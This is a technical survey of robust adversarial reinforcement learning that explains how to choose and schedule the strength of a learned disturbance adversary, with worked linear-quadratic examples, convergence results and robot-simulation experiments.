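# How strong to make a learned disturbance adversary: setting and scheduling its budget in robust reinforcement learning

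## What the adversary does and what its budget limits

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning is a method for training controllers, chiefly for robots and vehicles, that keep working when conditions differ from those in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to prefer the actions that bring more reward. The resulting rule for choosing an action in each situation is called a policy. Policies that do well in a simulator often fail when the floor is more slippery than the simulated one or the robot is carrying a load. The adversarial method therefore trains two policies together in the simulator. The protagonist performs the task, and the adversary disturbs the system to lower the protagonist's reward. After training, the designers deploy only the protagonist.

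In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced RARL, the deep-learning form of the method, which they modelled on H-infinity control, an older branch of control theory. They start from the observation that modelling errors act on a system much like extra forces. High friction, for instance, resembles a force at the contact points that opposes motion. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor observe in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) that a robot heavier than expected behaves as if something were pushing against it. The hypothesis is that a controller that withstands well-chosen forces will also withstand modelling errors that nobody listed in advance.

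The adversary's budget is the limit set on how strong those forces may be. Lee and Lee (2026) explain in *Taming the Adversary* that without a budget, the adversary can raise the protagonist's cost without bound by enlarging the disturbance, and learning breaks down before either policy becomes useful.

### The game and its objective

In a simulation of a pendulum balanced on a cart, for example, the state $s_t$ at time step $t$ consists of the positions and velocities of the cart and pendulum. Two policies, the protagonist $\mu$ and the adversary $\nu$, observe this state and act simultaneously. The protagonist chooses an action $a_t$, such as a push on the cart, and the adversary chooses a disturbance $w_t$, such as a shove to the pendulum. The simulator then computes the next state from $s_t$, $a_t$ and $w_t$, and gives the protagonist a reward $r_t$ and the adversary $-r_t$. This is a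 two-player zero-sum Markov game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss and the next state depends only on the current state and the two players' choices.

The return adds up the rewards of a whole run, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight:

$$J(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over chance events in the simulator and in the policies. The training objective is then

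$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu\,\in\,\mathcal{N}(b)} J(\mu,\nu),$$

where $b$ is the budget and $\mathcal{N}(b)$ the set of adversaries that keep within it. The formula reads from the inside out. For a given protagonist, find the adversary within budget that drives the return lowest; then choose the protagonist for which this lowest return is highest.

The budget $b$ determines the set of disturbances, $\mathcal{N}(b)$, over which the "min" is taken. A protagonist that solves the problem has a guaranteed minimum average return against every disturbance in this set, but no guarantee against disturbances outside it. Raising the budget extends the guarantee to more disturbances, but the guaranteed return can only fall or stay the same, because the adversary keeps all its earlier options and gains new ones.

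A game with finitely many states and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side gains by changing alone, and the order of "max" and "min" makes no difference. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) restates this standard result. Robots, however, have continuous states, and their policies are neural networks. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* that in this case an equilibrium between two single policies may not exist, and that the usual gradient methods can converge to points that are not equilibria. Training is therefore not guaranteed to reach the solution the formula describes.

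RARL approaches the target by training the two policies in turns, starting both from random parameters. The algorithm freezes the adversary, runs the simulator many times and updates the protagonist on the results for a set number of iterations. It then freezes the protagonist, updates the adversary in the same way, and repeats the cycle. The adversary has to keep learning because, as Pinto and colleagues note, a protagonist that trains against a fixed adversary can overfit to that adversary's behavior.

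Alternating training also means that the protagonist faces the current adversary, which may be unskilled early on and use its budget badly. Two runs with the same cap can therefore present their protagonists with quite different levels of difficulty. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the adversary's skill during training by making its choices largely random at first and more purposeful later.

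### Four forms of budget

The simplest budget is a hard cap on the size of the disturbance at each time step, $\|w_t\|\le w_{\max}$. With a cap of 5 newtons, for example, the adversary can push the pendulum with at most 5 newtons of force. RARL uses a hard cap, and setting it to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues also interpret the cap statistically. If all the conditions a controller might meet are ranked by how badly it performs in them, raising the cap amounts to training on a worse slice of the ranking.

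An action share, written $\alpha$, gives the adversary part of the control signal itself, and Tessler and colleagues define two versions. In the noisy version the system executes a blend of the protagonist's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a.$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and the protagonist commands full torque forwards (+1) while the adversary commands full torque backwards (−1). In the noisy version, the motor receives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's with probability $\alpha$ at each step, so the motor receives −1 about one step in ten and +1 otherwise. Tessler and colleagues compare the noisy version to a constant interfering force and the probabilistic one to a sudden push. When $\alpha=0$, the adversary has no effect.

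An action share adjusts to the strength of the robot's motors, while a cap in newtons does not. However, the adversary can produce only effects that the robot's own motors could produce, so no value of $\alpha$ lets it reproduce a sideways gust on a robot that cannot push sideways. Kamalaruban and colleagues state the same restriction in general terms.

The uncertainty radius limits how far the adversary may move physical parameters or transition probabilities from their nominal values. If a vehicle's nominal mass is 1,000 kg and the radius is 100 kg, the adversary may set the mass anywhere from 900 to 1,100 kg. If a wheel's nominal chance of slipping is 10 per cent and the radius is 0.05, the adversary may choose any chance from 5 to 15 per cent. The permitted values form the uncertainty set. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026)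 explains that distance can be measured between parameters or between whole probability distributions, and that the same radius means different things under each measure. Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic action share, another type of budget, is a special case of an uncertainty set, one that contains exactly those systems in which some other policy takes over with probability $\alpha$.

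A disturbance price works differently. It forbids nothing and charges the adversary for what it uses. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, write the problem in costs, which the protagonist minimises and the adversary maximises, and set the cost of each step at

$$c_t-\lambda\,\|w_t\|^2,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of the task and $\lambda$ the price (they write it $\eta^2$). In the language of rewards this adds $\lambda\|w_t\|^2$ to the quantity that the adversary minimises, so the budget moves from under the "min" into the sum itself. With a price of 2 per squared newton, a push of 1 newton costs the adversary 2 and a push of 3 newtons costs 18. The harder push pays only if it does at least 16 more units of damage. A lower price means a stronger adversary, whereas a lower cap, share or radius means a weaker one. The exact form of the charge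 matters too. In the objective of *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) the adversary pays in proportion to the size of the disturbance, without the square, so doubling a push doubles the bill instead of quadrupling it.

If there is a hard cap on the size of each push, the adversary may as well push at full strength in every step where pushing does any harm, because it gains nothing by holding back. If there is instead a penalty on effort, the adversary does better to save its effort for when a push does the most damage, and the penalty alone doesn't prevent a very large push then. A designer can combine the cap and the penalty.

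### Where, how often and how fast

A limit in newtons leaves out much of the budget, including where the force is applied. In RARL, the designers choose the location. The adversary pushes the centre of the pendulum, the single foot of a hopping robot, or the torso and both feet of a running one. Five newtons on a hopper's foot in mid-air is a different disturbance from five newtons on its torso. Pinto and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage because the designer can aim the adversary at known weak points and give it powers the protagonist lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction.

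How often the adversary may choose matters at least as much. An adversary that picks a new vehicle mass at every step can make the vehicle heavy whenever it has to accelerate and light whenever weight would help it grip the road, which no real vehicle does. An adversary that picks one mass per episode (one full run of the task) has the same radius but far less power. According to Schott and colleagues, step-by-step choices can compound until the protagonist cannot recover, while a choice fixed for the whole episode usually leaves the task solvable but can miss weaknesses that only a well-timed disturbance would expose.

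Between these extremes lies a limit on the rate of change. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, let the adversary alter a parameter $\psi$ at each step by no more than a fixed amount $L$:

$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L.$$

If $L$ is 1 kg, the vehicle above needs 200 steps to go from its lightest to its heaviest. This limit suits gradual changes, such as drifting tyre pressure or a draining fuel tank, better than sudden ones like a collision.

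A budget can also vary with the state. Schott and colleagues give the example of a robot that easily absorbs a shove in an open field but cannot cross a narrow bridge under the same shove. Their rule sets the strength of the disturbance in each state so that a policy can still earn a fixed fraction of the return at stake. If the best possible return is 100 without disturbance and 0 under the worst disturbance in the set, a fraction of 0.6 restricts the adversary to disturbances under which a well-adapted policy could still earn 60.

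### Two ways in which a strong adversary does harm

A budget that is too small exposes the protagonist to hardly anything it would not have met anyway. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes fixing this by hand, raising the magnitude until the protagonist gets enough adversarial training but stopping while it can still reach its former performance. A budget that is too large is harder to diagnose because it produces two failures with different causes, and discussions of "too strong" an adversary often conflate them.

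In one of them, the protagonist never learns. The pendulum falls in every run whatever the protagonist tries, so all its attempts earn about the same poor reward and it cannot tell better actions from worse ones. Sometimes this happens because the task is impossible. Pinto and colleagues point out that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success. Sometimes a good policy exists, but the half-trained protagonist cannot find it. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes this case as an adversary too "strong" for the current protagonist to recover from. A budget schedule, a rule that changes the budget during training, cannot help if the final budget makes the task impossible. But if a good policy exists, a schedule that starts the adversary weak and gradually strengthens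 it may lead the protagonist to a good policy that it could not have found from scratch.

The other failure is over-conservatism. Learning succeeds, but the protagonist's policy is fitted to the adversary and is needlessly slow or inefficient in use. A walking robot trained against a violent shove at every step will crouch and shuffle. This lowers nominal performance, which is the return with no disturbance and unchanged physical parameters.

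Schott and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid of squares, where one square is a rewarded goal and some are traps. They compute the worst-case policy by robust value iteration, which converges to the exact answer when the model is known, so learning difficulties cannot affect the result. With a rather large uncertainty radius, the policy avoids the path to the goal. That is the correct decision given what the adversary could do near the traps, so longer training or a gentler schedule would lead to the same policy. Only a smaller final budget, or one of a different shape, would change it.

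A robust policy should still take a safe detour around the bridge if doing so loses little reward. Whether a loss of nominal performance counts as over-conservatism depends on how strong the disturbances are in actual use, which we can't determine from the training game.

### Two ways of testing the result

Return against the training adversary is a poor measure of robustness because the agent and the adversary have adapted to each other, so researchers use two other kinds of test.

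A best-response test freezes the finished protagonist and trains a new adversary against it under a stated budget. This estimates the inner "min" of the objective for that protagonist. The true worst-case return can only be equal to or lower than the estimate, because an adversary that has learned badly leaves the return too high. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) adds that the training settings that produce the most damaging adversary differ between protagonists, so trying only a few settings may overrate some policies more than others. Policies under comparison also need the same test budget, whatever budgets they trained with.

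A transfer test uses conditions that nobody optimised against the protagonist, such as a constant push, a heavier torso or lower friction. The tester usually sweeps a range of values and records the return at each.

The transfer test and the best-response test can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one walking robot covers 100 metres in a minute undisturbed and 95 metres under a constant sideways push, but falls after 10 metres when a trained adversary times its shoves to when all the weight is on one foot. Another robot shuffles and covers 70, 68 and 60 metres in the same three trials. The fast walker does better on the transfer test, which uses the constant push, but the shuffler does better on the best-response test, which uses the trained adversary. The rankings differ because a constant push almost never exposes a weakness that lasts a tenth of a second, while a learning adversary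 searches for such weaknesses.

A protagonist can also do well in a best-response test but poorly in a transfer test. If it trained against forces on its feet, it has an advantage in a best-response test that applies the same kind of force. That advantage may vanish when its torso carries a heavy load, because nothing in training resembled a load. The best-response test measures the worst case only within one set of disturbances. A transfer test can sample conditions outside that set, but only those the tester thought to include.

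## Linear systems, where the largest tolerable budget can be computed

In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control action and the disturbance, with fixed weights. A pendulum close to upright behaves almost linearly, but a walking robot doesn't. The linear case is still useful because we can calculate the largest tolerable budget, and so tell whether a training run failed because the budget was too large for any protagonist to withstand or because the protagonist needed more training.

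### A hard cap against limited motors

Let the state $x$ be the tilt of an unstable object, which the protagonist should keep near zero:

$$x_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad |u_t|\le 1,\quad |w_t|\le W.$$

Left alone, the tilt grows by 10 per cent per step. The motors limit the protagonist's correction $u$ to 1, and the hard cap limits the adversary's push $w$ to $W$. Suppose the object leans to the right. The protagonist can at most push left with strength 1, while the adversary pushes right with strength $W$. The tilt stops growing only if $1.1x-1+W\le x$, so the protagonist can hold only those states with

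$$|x|\le\frac{1-W}{0.1}.$$

With no adversary, this range extends to a tilt of 10. A cap of 0.5 shrinks it to 5, and a cap of 0.9 shrinks it to 1.

Control fails slightly before $W=1$, the point where the adversary is as strong as the motors and the formula's range shrinks to zero. The protagonist has to choose $u$ without knowing $w$, so even from perfect balance one push can move the tilt to $W$. The range must include that tilt, which requires $(1-W)/0.1\ge W$, or $W\le 10/11\approx 0.909$. At $W=0.95$, for example, the formula gives a range of 0.5, but the first push can move the tilt from 0 to 0.95, and full-strength correction can then no longer stop it growing. Only a controller that saw each push before responding could keep control until $W$ reached 1.

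Above a budget of 0.909, no schedule can make the task possible. At 0.9 the task is possible, but a half-trained protagonist that lets the tilt reach 1.5 cannot recover if the adversary keeps pushing outwards. Starting with a cap of 0.5 would give the protagonist five times as much room for error while it learns.

### A disturbance price that is too low

The second example has no limit on either push. The system is $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$, and the cost of each step is

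$$x_t^2+u_t^2-\lambda w_t^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the disturbance price. If the total cost from state $x$ is finite, it has the form $Px^2$ for some number $P$, which a calculation over one step determines.

Write $y=x+u$ for the state after the protagonist's correction. The adversary chooses $w$ to maximise $P(y+w)^2-\lambda w^2$. If $P<\lambda$, the charge eventually outgrows the damage, and the best push is $w=Py/(\lambda-P)$. The future cost is then $My^2$, with $M=\lambda P/(\lambda-P)$. The protagonist anticipates this and minimises $u^2+M(x+u)^2$, which gives $u=-Kx$ with $K=M/(1+M)$. Adding $x^2$ for the current step gives $P=1+K$, so $K=P-1$. Substituting for $M$ leaves

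$$P^2-P=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1},\qquad P=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4\lambda}{\lambda-1}}\right).$$

This is the game's Riccati equation, which determines $P$ in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The solution is valid only if $P<\lambda$. $P$ equals $\lambda$ at $\lambda=2$ and is smaller than $\lambda$ only when $\lambda>2$, so the critical value of $\lambda$ is 2.

A lower penalty fails even with $K=1$, which cancels the whole state at every step and leaves $x_{t+1}=w_t$. A push of size $w$ then adds $w^2$ to the protagonist's cost for the deviation and another $w^2$ for correcting it. If the penalty is 1.5 per unit of $w^2$, the adversary loses $1.5w^2$ and does $2w^2$ of damage, and a push ten times as hard multiplies its net gain by a hundred. No other $K$ reduces the worst damage per unit of $w^2$ below 2. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness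 Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, prove more generally that, for systems with many state variables, a controller with finite worst-case cost exists if and only if the matrix Riccati equation has a solution that stays below the penalty.

The table gives the protagonist's policy at four values of the disturbance penalty. The nominal cost factor is the total cost without disturbance, divided by the square of the starting state, and equals $(1+K^2)/(1-(1-K)^2)$. The worst-case gain measures how strongly the system can amplify a disturbance.

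| Disturbance price $\lambda$ | $K$ | Nominal cost factor | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no adversary) | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 1.731 | 1.57 |
| 2 (limit) | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

Going from no adversary to a price of 4 lowers the worst-case gain by 13 per cent and raises the nominal cost by about 3 per cent. Going from 4 to the critical value lowers the gain by another 15 per cent but raises the nominal cost by a further 20 per cent. A designer who sets the price just above the critical value therefore accepts a much larger rise in nominal cost for a similar further reduction in gain.

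Lee and colleagues find the same pattern in general. Their upper and lower bounds on the extra nominal cost are both proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, so halving a large $\lambda$ roughly quadruples the extra cost. In the example, the extra cost is 0.003 at $\lambda = 16$, 0.011 at $\lambda = 8$ and 0.055 at $\lambda = 4$. The bounds also depend on the system. The extra cost is small where the motors can easily move every part of the state, and large where the ordinary controller lets disturbances build up in some direction.

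### A price limits energy, not single pushes

Control theorists call the worst-case gain the H-infinity norm. Lee and Lee describe it as a ratio of energies, where the energy of a signal is the sum of its squares over time. For the example, starting from $x=0$,

$$\|T\|_\infty=\sup_{w\ne 0}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (x_t^2+u_t^2)}{\sum_t w_t^2}}.$$

The "sup" means the highest value that any disturbance can reach or approach. With $K=0.618$, the worst disturbance is a long constant push. A push of 1 moves the state to 1.618, where the correction of −1 cancels it. At each step, the squared state plus the squared correction is then $1.618^2+1^2=3.618$. The square root of this is 1.90, the first gain in the table.

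If the game has a finite value with penalty weight $\lambda$ on disturbance energy, the protagonist's total cost from $x=0$ is at most $\lambda$ times that energy. The closed-loop H-infinity norm is therefore at most $\sqrt\lambda$. A weight of 4 guarantees a gain of at most 2, and the controller in the table has a gain of 1.66.

Lee and colleagues also compute the penalty weight on the adversary's squared push that corresponds to a given energy budget. They add random noise to the system and limit the adversary's average squared push to $\varepsilon$. Their algorithm tries a penalty weight, computes the best adversary's average squared push under it, and adjusts the weight until that average matches $\varepsilon$. In the example, a weight of 4 corresponds to an average squared push of about 0.76 when the noise has variance 1 and about 3.0 when it has variance 4, so a designer cannot convert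 a penalty weight into an energy budget without knowing how noisy the system is.

No such conversion exists for a hard cap on each push. With a penalty of 4 and no noise, the adversary's best push is $w=0.19x$, so it pushes with 0.19 when the state is 1 and 19 when the state is 100. An adversary under a hard cap of 1 can push at full strength forever, so its total energy can grow without limit. Knowing that gusts never exceed 5 newtons therefore doesn't tell the designer what penalty to set.

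### Early learning with a disturbance price

Morimoto and Doya brought this game into reinforcement learning well before RARL, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (journal version 2005). They used the H-infinity norm because of the small gain theorem, which treats modelling errors as disturbances that depend on the system's behaviour. If the worst-case gain is at most $\gamma$, the system stays stable under any stable error whose gain is below $1/\gamma$. In the example above, $K=0.618$ tolerates errors with a gain up to 0.53, and $K=1$ up to 0.71.

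Morimoto and Doya trained an "actor" against a "disturber" on a simulated pendulum weighing 1 kg. They noted that no suitable policies exist if the penalty on disturbance is too low. Near the upright position, where the pendulum is almost linear, they set the penalty at 4, and the learned policies came close to the solution of the Riccati equation. Morimoto and Doya started from a stabilizing controller designed in advance because this made learning steadier.

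In a harder task, the pendulum had to swing up from hanging. After training with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, the robust controller could also swing up a 3 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.3, but an ordinary learned controller could not. With the original mass and friction, the ordinary controller needed fewer swings, so the robust controller had slightly worse nominal performance. Morimoto and Doya report only one value of the disturbance penalty for each task, so their results don't show how the benefit or the loss changes with the penalty.

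### Training can fail at a price the task allows

A disturbance penalty above the critical value guarantees that a solution exists, but not that training will find it. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied RARL's alternating updates to linear systems with such a penalty. The protagonist's policy is $u=-Kx$ and the adversary's is $w=-Lx$, so in one dimension training adjusts two numbers. Under standard conditions, every point at which both gradients vanish is a Nash equilibrium, so if training converges, it converges to an equilibrium. But training can also destabilise the system, making the state grow without limit. The total cost is then undefined and learning cannot continue. The paper's examples use exact gradients, so sampling errors did not cause the failures.

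Their main example is

$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t,$$

with cost $x^2+u^2-2.0736w^2$. The equilibrium has $K=-5.50$, with a minus sign because $u$ enters the equation negatively. The critical price for this system is about 0.83, so the chosen price of 2.07 is roughly two and a half times as high as it needs to be.

Zhang and colleagues started from the controller $K=-4.6$. Without an adversary, this controller is stable, and the state shrinks to 63 per cent of its size at each step. When they trained the adversary against it, the adversary's policy moved into the region where the system diverges, even with a tiny step size. Against this controller, the worst disturbance does 1.76 times as much damage as the adversary is penalised for it, so the adversary can always gain by making the disturbance larger and has no best response. Against the equilibrium controller, the ratio is only 0.57.

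The initial controller must therefore be robustly stabilising, which means that it stabilises the system without disturbance and keeps the H-infinity norm below 1 when disturbance energy is weighted by its penalty coefficient. Of the two controllers $K=-4.6$ and $K=-6.6$, with norms of 1.33 and 0.95, only the second meets the norm condition.

Even from $K=-6.6$, alternating updates can fail. Zhang and colleagues first trained the adversary to its best response, $L=-2.56$, then froze it and trained the protagonist for many steps. The protagonist's policy drifted towards instability because the penalty on the adversary's disturbance is subtracted from the total that the protagonist minimises. At each step, the frozen adversary's penalty subtracts $13.6x^2$ from that total, while the state itself adds only $x^2$. The protagonist can therefore lower its total by weakening its control and letting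 the state grow. An adversary that was still learning would change its policy to avoid the penalty.

The algorithm they prove safe has two loops. In the inner loop, the adversary trains until it reaches its best response to the current protagonist. In the outer loop, the protagonist takes one gradient step, no larger than a limit they derive, and the adversary then trains again. If the initial controller is robustly stabilising, every later controller is too, and $K$ converges to its equilibrium value with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of protagonist updates. The proof relies on the adversary being fully trained before each of these updates.

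These conditions are sufficient, but Zhang and colleagues do not show they are necessary. In their simulations, updating both policies at the same time usually worked from a robustly stabilising start, but some runs with several adversary updates per protagonist update failed from such a start. Zhang and colleagues leave open which conditions the simpler methods need.

To find a suitable start, the method first adjusts $K$ to reduce its H-infinity norm, ignoring the game until the norm falls below 1. Starting from $K=-4.6$, the norm falls below 1 at about $K=-4.95$, and ordinary alternating updates then converge quickly. The method requires calculating the norm or estimating it from data.

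A budget schedule would also solve the problem in this example. With a disturbance penalty of 4 instead of 2.07, $K=-4.6$ already passes the test. The equilibrium against this weaker adversary is $K=-5.35$, which also passes the test at 2.07, with a norm of 0.80. Training first at 4 and then at 2.07 therefore meets the theorem's starting condition at both stages.

### Learning without a known model

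Other researchers have changed the order of the loops and removed the need for a known model. In *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019), Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi fully retrain the protagonist after each adversary update. If the undisturbed problem has a stable solution, the adversary can start with no disturbance, which avoids the search for a robustly stabilising controller.

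In *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) learn controllers from sampled runs of fixed length and prove how many samples are enough. They also explain why learning with an adversary is riskier than ordinary linear control. In ordinary control, the objective being minimized rises to infinity as a controller approaches instability, so an algorithm that lowers the objective stays away from instability. With an adversary, the objective can stay finite right up to the point where robustness is lost. Errors in an estimated gradient can then push the controller past that point without warning, so the proof has to keep the controller a fixed distance from it.

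Another approach is to estimate the system from data and solve the Riccati equation for the estimate. However, the penalty on the disturbance must exceed a critical value that depends on the system. For $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t+w_t$ with $a\ge 1$, this value is $1+a^2$. A penalty of 3 is high enough if $a=1$, but if early data give an estimate of $a=1.5$, the critical value for the estimate is 3.25 and the equation has no valid solution. In *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos (2026) therefore move from the last usable model towards the new estimate only as far as the equation remains solvable with a safety margin. They prove that the regret from learning grows no faster than the square root of the running time if the algorithm starts with a usable model and the data are varied enough.

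Keivan, Havens and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free $\mu$ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use the two-loop method as part of a procedure for handling modelling errors with a known structure, such as an error confined to one component. They support the procedure with numerical experiments. Searching directly for the controller with the smallest H-infinity norm is harder still, because the norm is neither smooth nor convex in the controller's parameters. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings and Its Application to State-Feedback* (2026) still treats how fast such searches converge as a research question.

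### Limited motors, contact and neural policies

A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang, Hu and Başar's paper objected that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. Motor limits alone are enough to invalidate the results on price. Suppose a price replaces the hard cap in the first example, where the motor limit is 1. A single push of 11 from balance moves the tilt beyond 10, and the protagonist can never bring it back. The price is charged once, while the undiscounted cost grows forever, so no finite price makes the push unprofitable. In most robot simulators a fall ends the run, which makes the loss finite. If a fall costs 1,000 units and takes a push of 11 newtons, any price above about 8.3 makes that push unprofitable. The critical price then depends on the penalty for falling as well as on the physics. A hard cap below 11 newtons would rule out the push directly.

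Contact with the ground causes a different problem because it violates the Riccati equation's assumption that doubling a push doubles its effect in every state. A shove that a walking robot absorbs with both feet on the ground may topple it during a step, and a slightly harder shove may make a foot slip. The largest tolerable disturbance therefore varies from moment to moment, and a single gain calculated near one posture is a poor guide to the limit in others. Lee and Lee add that the exact game-theoretic methods are tractable only for systems with few state variables.

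With neural policies, the designer also loses the two checks that make the two-loop method safe. There is no simple test of whether the initial protagonist is robustly stabilising, and the designer cannot confirm that the adversary has reached its best response. The quadrotor method in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, which penalises the disturbance, alternates gradient steps between the two networks instead. *MAGICS* (2024) proves convergence for parameterised policies, but only when training starts close to an equilibrium and the disturbance policy learns faster than the controller by a large enough factor.

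In practice, a fast-learning adversary is often the problem. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, observe that on systems that are hard to stabilise, such as a double pendulum, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. Practice differs from the proofs because the proofs start with a protagonist that can already withstand the adversary's best response or is close to equilibrium, whereas RARL starts with random parameters. A random controller drops a double pendulum even without an adversary.

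## A fixed force cap and what happens when it is raised

Nobody can compute in advance the largest budget a neural policy can tolerate, so designers choose a force cap, train, and check whether the protagonist can still perform its task. In RARL, they decide before training which bodies the adversary may push and how hard, and both settings stay fixed throughout.

### The budget in RARL

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in this research. The tasks included HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper (a one-legged jumper), Walker2D (a two-legged walker) and Swimmer (a three-link chain in a viscous fluid).

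| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Force components | What the protagonist controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pendulum | 2 | One force on the cart |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 6 | 6 joints |
| Swimmer | Centre of the robot | 3 | 2 joints |
| Hopper | Foot | 2 | 3 joints |
| Walker2D | Both feet | 4 | 6 joints |

The same cap therefore gives the adversary different powers in different tasks. If the cap applies to each component separately, the HalfCheetah adversary can push forwards with three times the total force of the Hopper adversary, because it pushes at three points instead of one.

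Pinto and colleagues trained 50 protagonists per task from different random starts and compared them with protagonists trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. On the pendulum the two methods did about equally well. On the other four tasks RARL earned a higher average return with less variation between runs, even with no disturbance in the test, so training against an adversary at the forces they used did not reduce nominal performance. RARL also did better in a best-response test and in transfer tests with changed mass and friction.

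In describing the five set-ups, Pinto and colleagues specify where the adversary pushes but not its maximum force, and none of their experiments varies that maximum. Their results show that some cap works on each task, but they don't show how carefully it had to be chosen.

### Does the cap act like a percentile?

Pinto and colleagues liken raising the cap to training on a worse slice of the possible conditions. An earlier method, EPOpt, selects such a slice directly, by training on many simulated versions of a robot and keeping only the runs with the lowest returns. Its objective is the conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction $q$ of conditions:

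$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(\mu)=\mathbb{E}\big[J\mid J\le Q_q\big],$$

where $J$ is the return of protagonist $\mu$ under randomly drawn conditions and $Q_q$ the value below which a fraction $q$ of the returns fall. The claim is that in RARL the size of the force takes the place of $q$.

The comparison is right about direction, since lowering $q$ lowers the average and raising the cap lowers the guaranteed minimum, but it gives no way to convert one setting into the other. Suppose a robot may meet 100 equally likely steady winds, from 0.1 to 10 newtons, and that stronger winds always do more harm. No cap restricts the adversary to the worst 10 per cent, which are the winds from 9.1 to 10 newtons. An adversary capped at 5 newtons cannot produce any of them. One capped at 10 newtons can, but it can also reverse its push at every step, which none of the 100 winds does.

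Unlike a cap, a percentile also depends on how often conditions occur. If 10-newton winds became ten times rarer, the worst tenth of conditions would shift towards milder winds, but the game with a capped adversary would stay the same.

The claim also assumes that an adversary with more force does more damage, but a poorly trained one may not. Testing the claim would require training protagonists at several caps and comparing them with protagonists trained at several values of $q$.

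### Very large forces and biased sampling

Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces bias the sampling and make learning unstable. A reinforcement learner trains on the states it visits. If the adversary topples a pendulum within the first ten steps of every episode, nearly all the data come from a falling pendulum, and the protagonist gets no practice at holding it upright. The bias persists because the pendulum will fall just as early in the next batch if the protagonist hasn't learned to balance it.

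*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* shows the bias in data from a walking robot by plotting its torso height, uprightness and forward speed at 50,000 randomly chosen training steps. Under ordinary adversarial training, the points scatter widely and are skewed towards a low torso, poor posture and almost no speed, which means the robot spent much of its training collapsing or already on the ground.

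The study compared three adversaries on this task over five seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run). When the robot was close to falling, one adversary attacked harder, one eased off, and one made no adjustment. Easing off gave clearly higher returns and less variation, while attacking harder made training unstable. An extra push apparently teaches a robot very little when it is already falling. Schott and colleagues similarly object that a fixed radius is often too destructive, although their experiments disturb what the robot observes and apply no forces.

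### Raising the cap from 1.3 to 5.8

Zhai and colleagues varied the upper force limit, which the original RARL experiments did not do. They used the adversarial versions that Pinto's group had built of four tasks: the single pendulum, a double pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They trained RARL with limits between 1.3 and 5.8 (they give no unit), using seven seeds for each setting.

They trained every protagonist with the robot's normal masses. For testing, they multiplied the masses of two body parts by factors from 0.1 to 1.9 in steps of 0.2, which gave 100 combinations. An episode counted as a success if the robot kept going beyond a set number of time steps. A combination counted as handled if at most 13 of its 700 episodes failed (fewer than 2 per cent).

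Before the sweep, with one standard setting per task, RARL had handled more combinations than training without an adversary on all four tasks:

| Task | No adversary | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 59.2 | 72.8 |
| Double pendulum | 36.3 | 40.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 66.7 | 82.5 |
| Hopper | 14.6 | 20.4 |

When Zhai and colleagues raised the cap, the effect depended on the task. On both pendulums, RARL worked up to a certain cap, beyond which the number of combinations it handled dropped rapidly and training no longer produced a stable controller. On HalfCheetah, the cap made no significant difference anywhere in the range. On Hopper, the result rose and fell with no clear trend as the cap increased. The paper's own method, which constrains both policies for stability, kept working at higher caps than RARL did on the pendulums.

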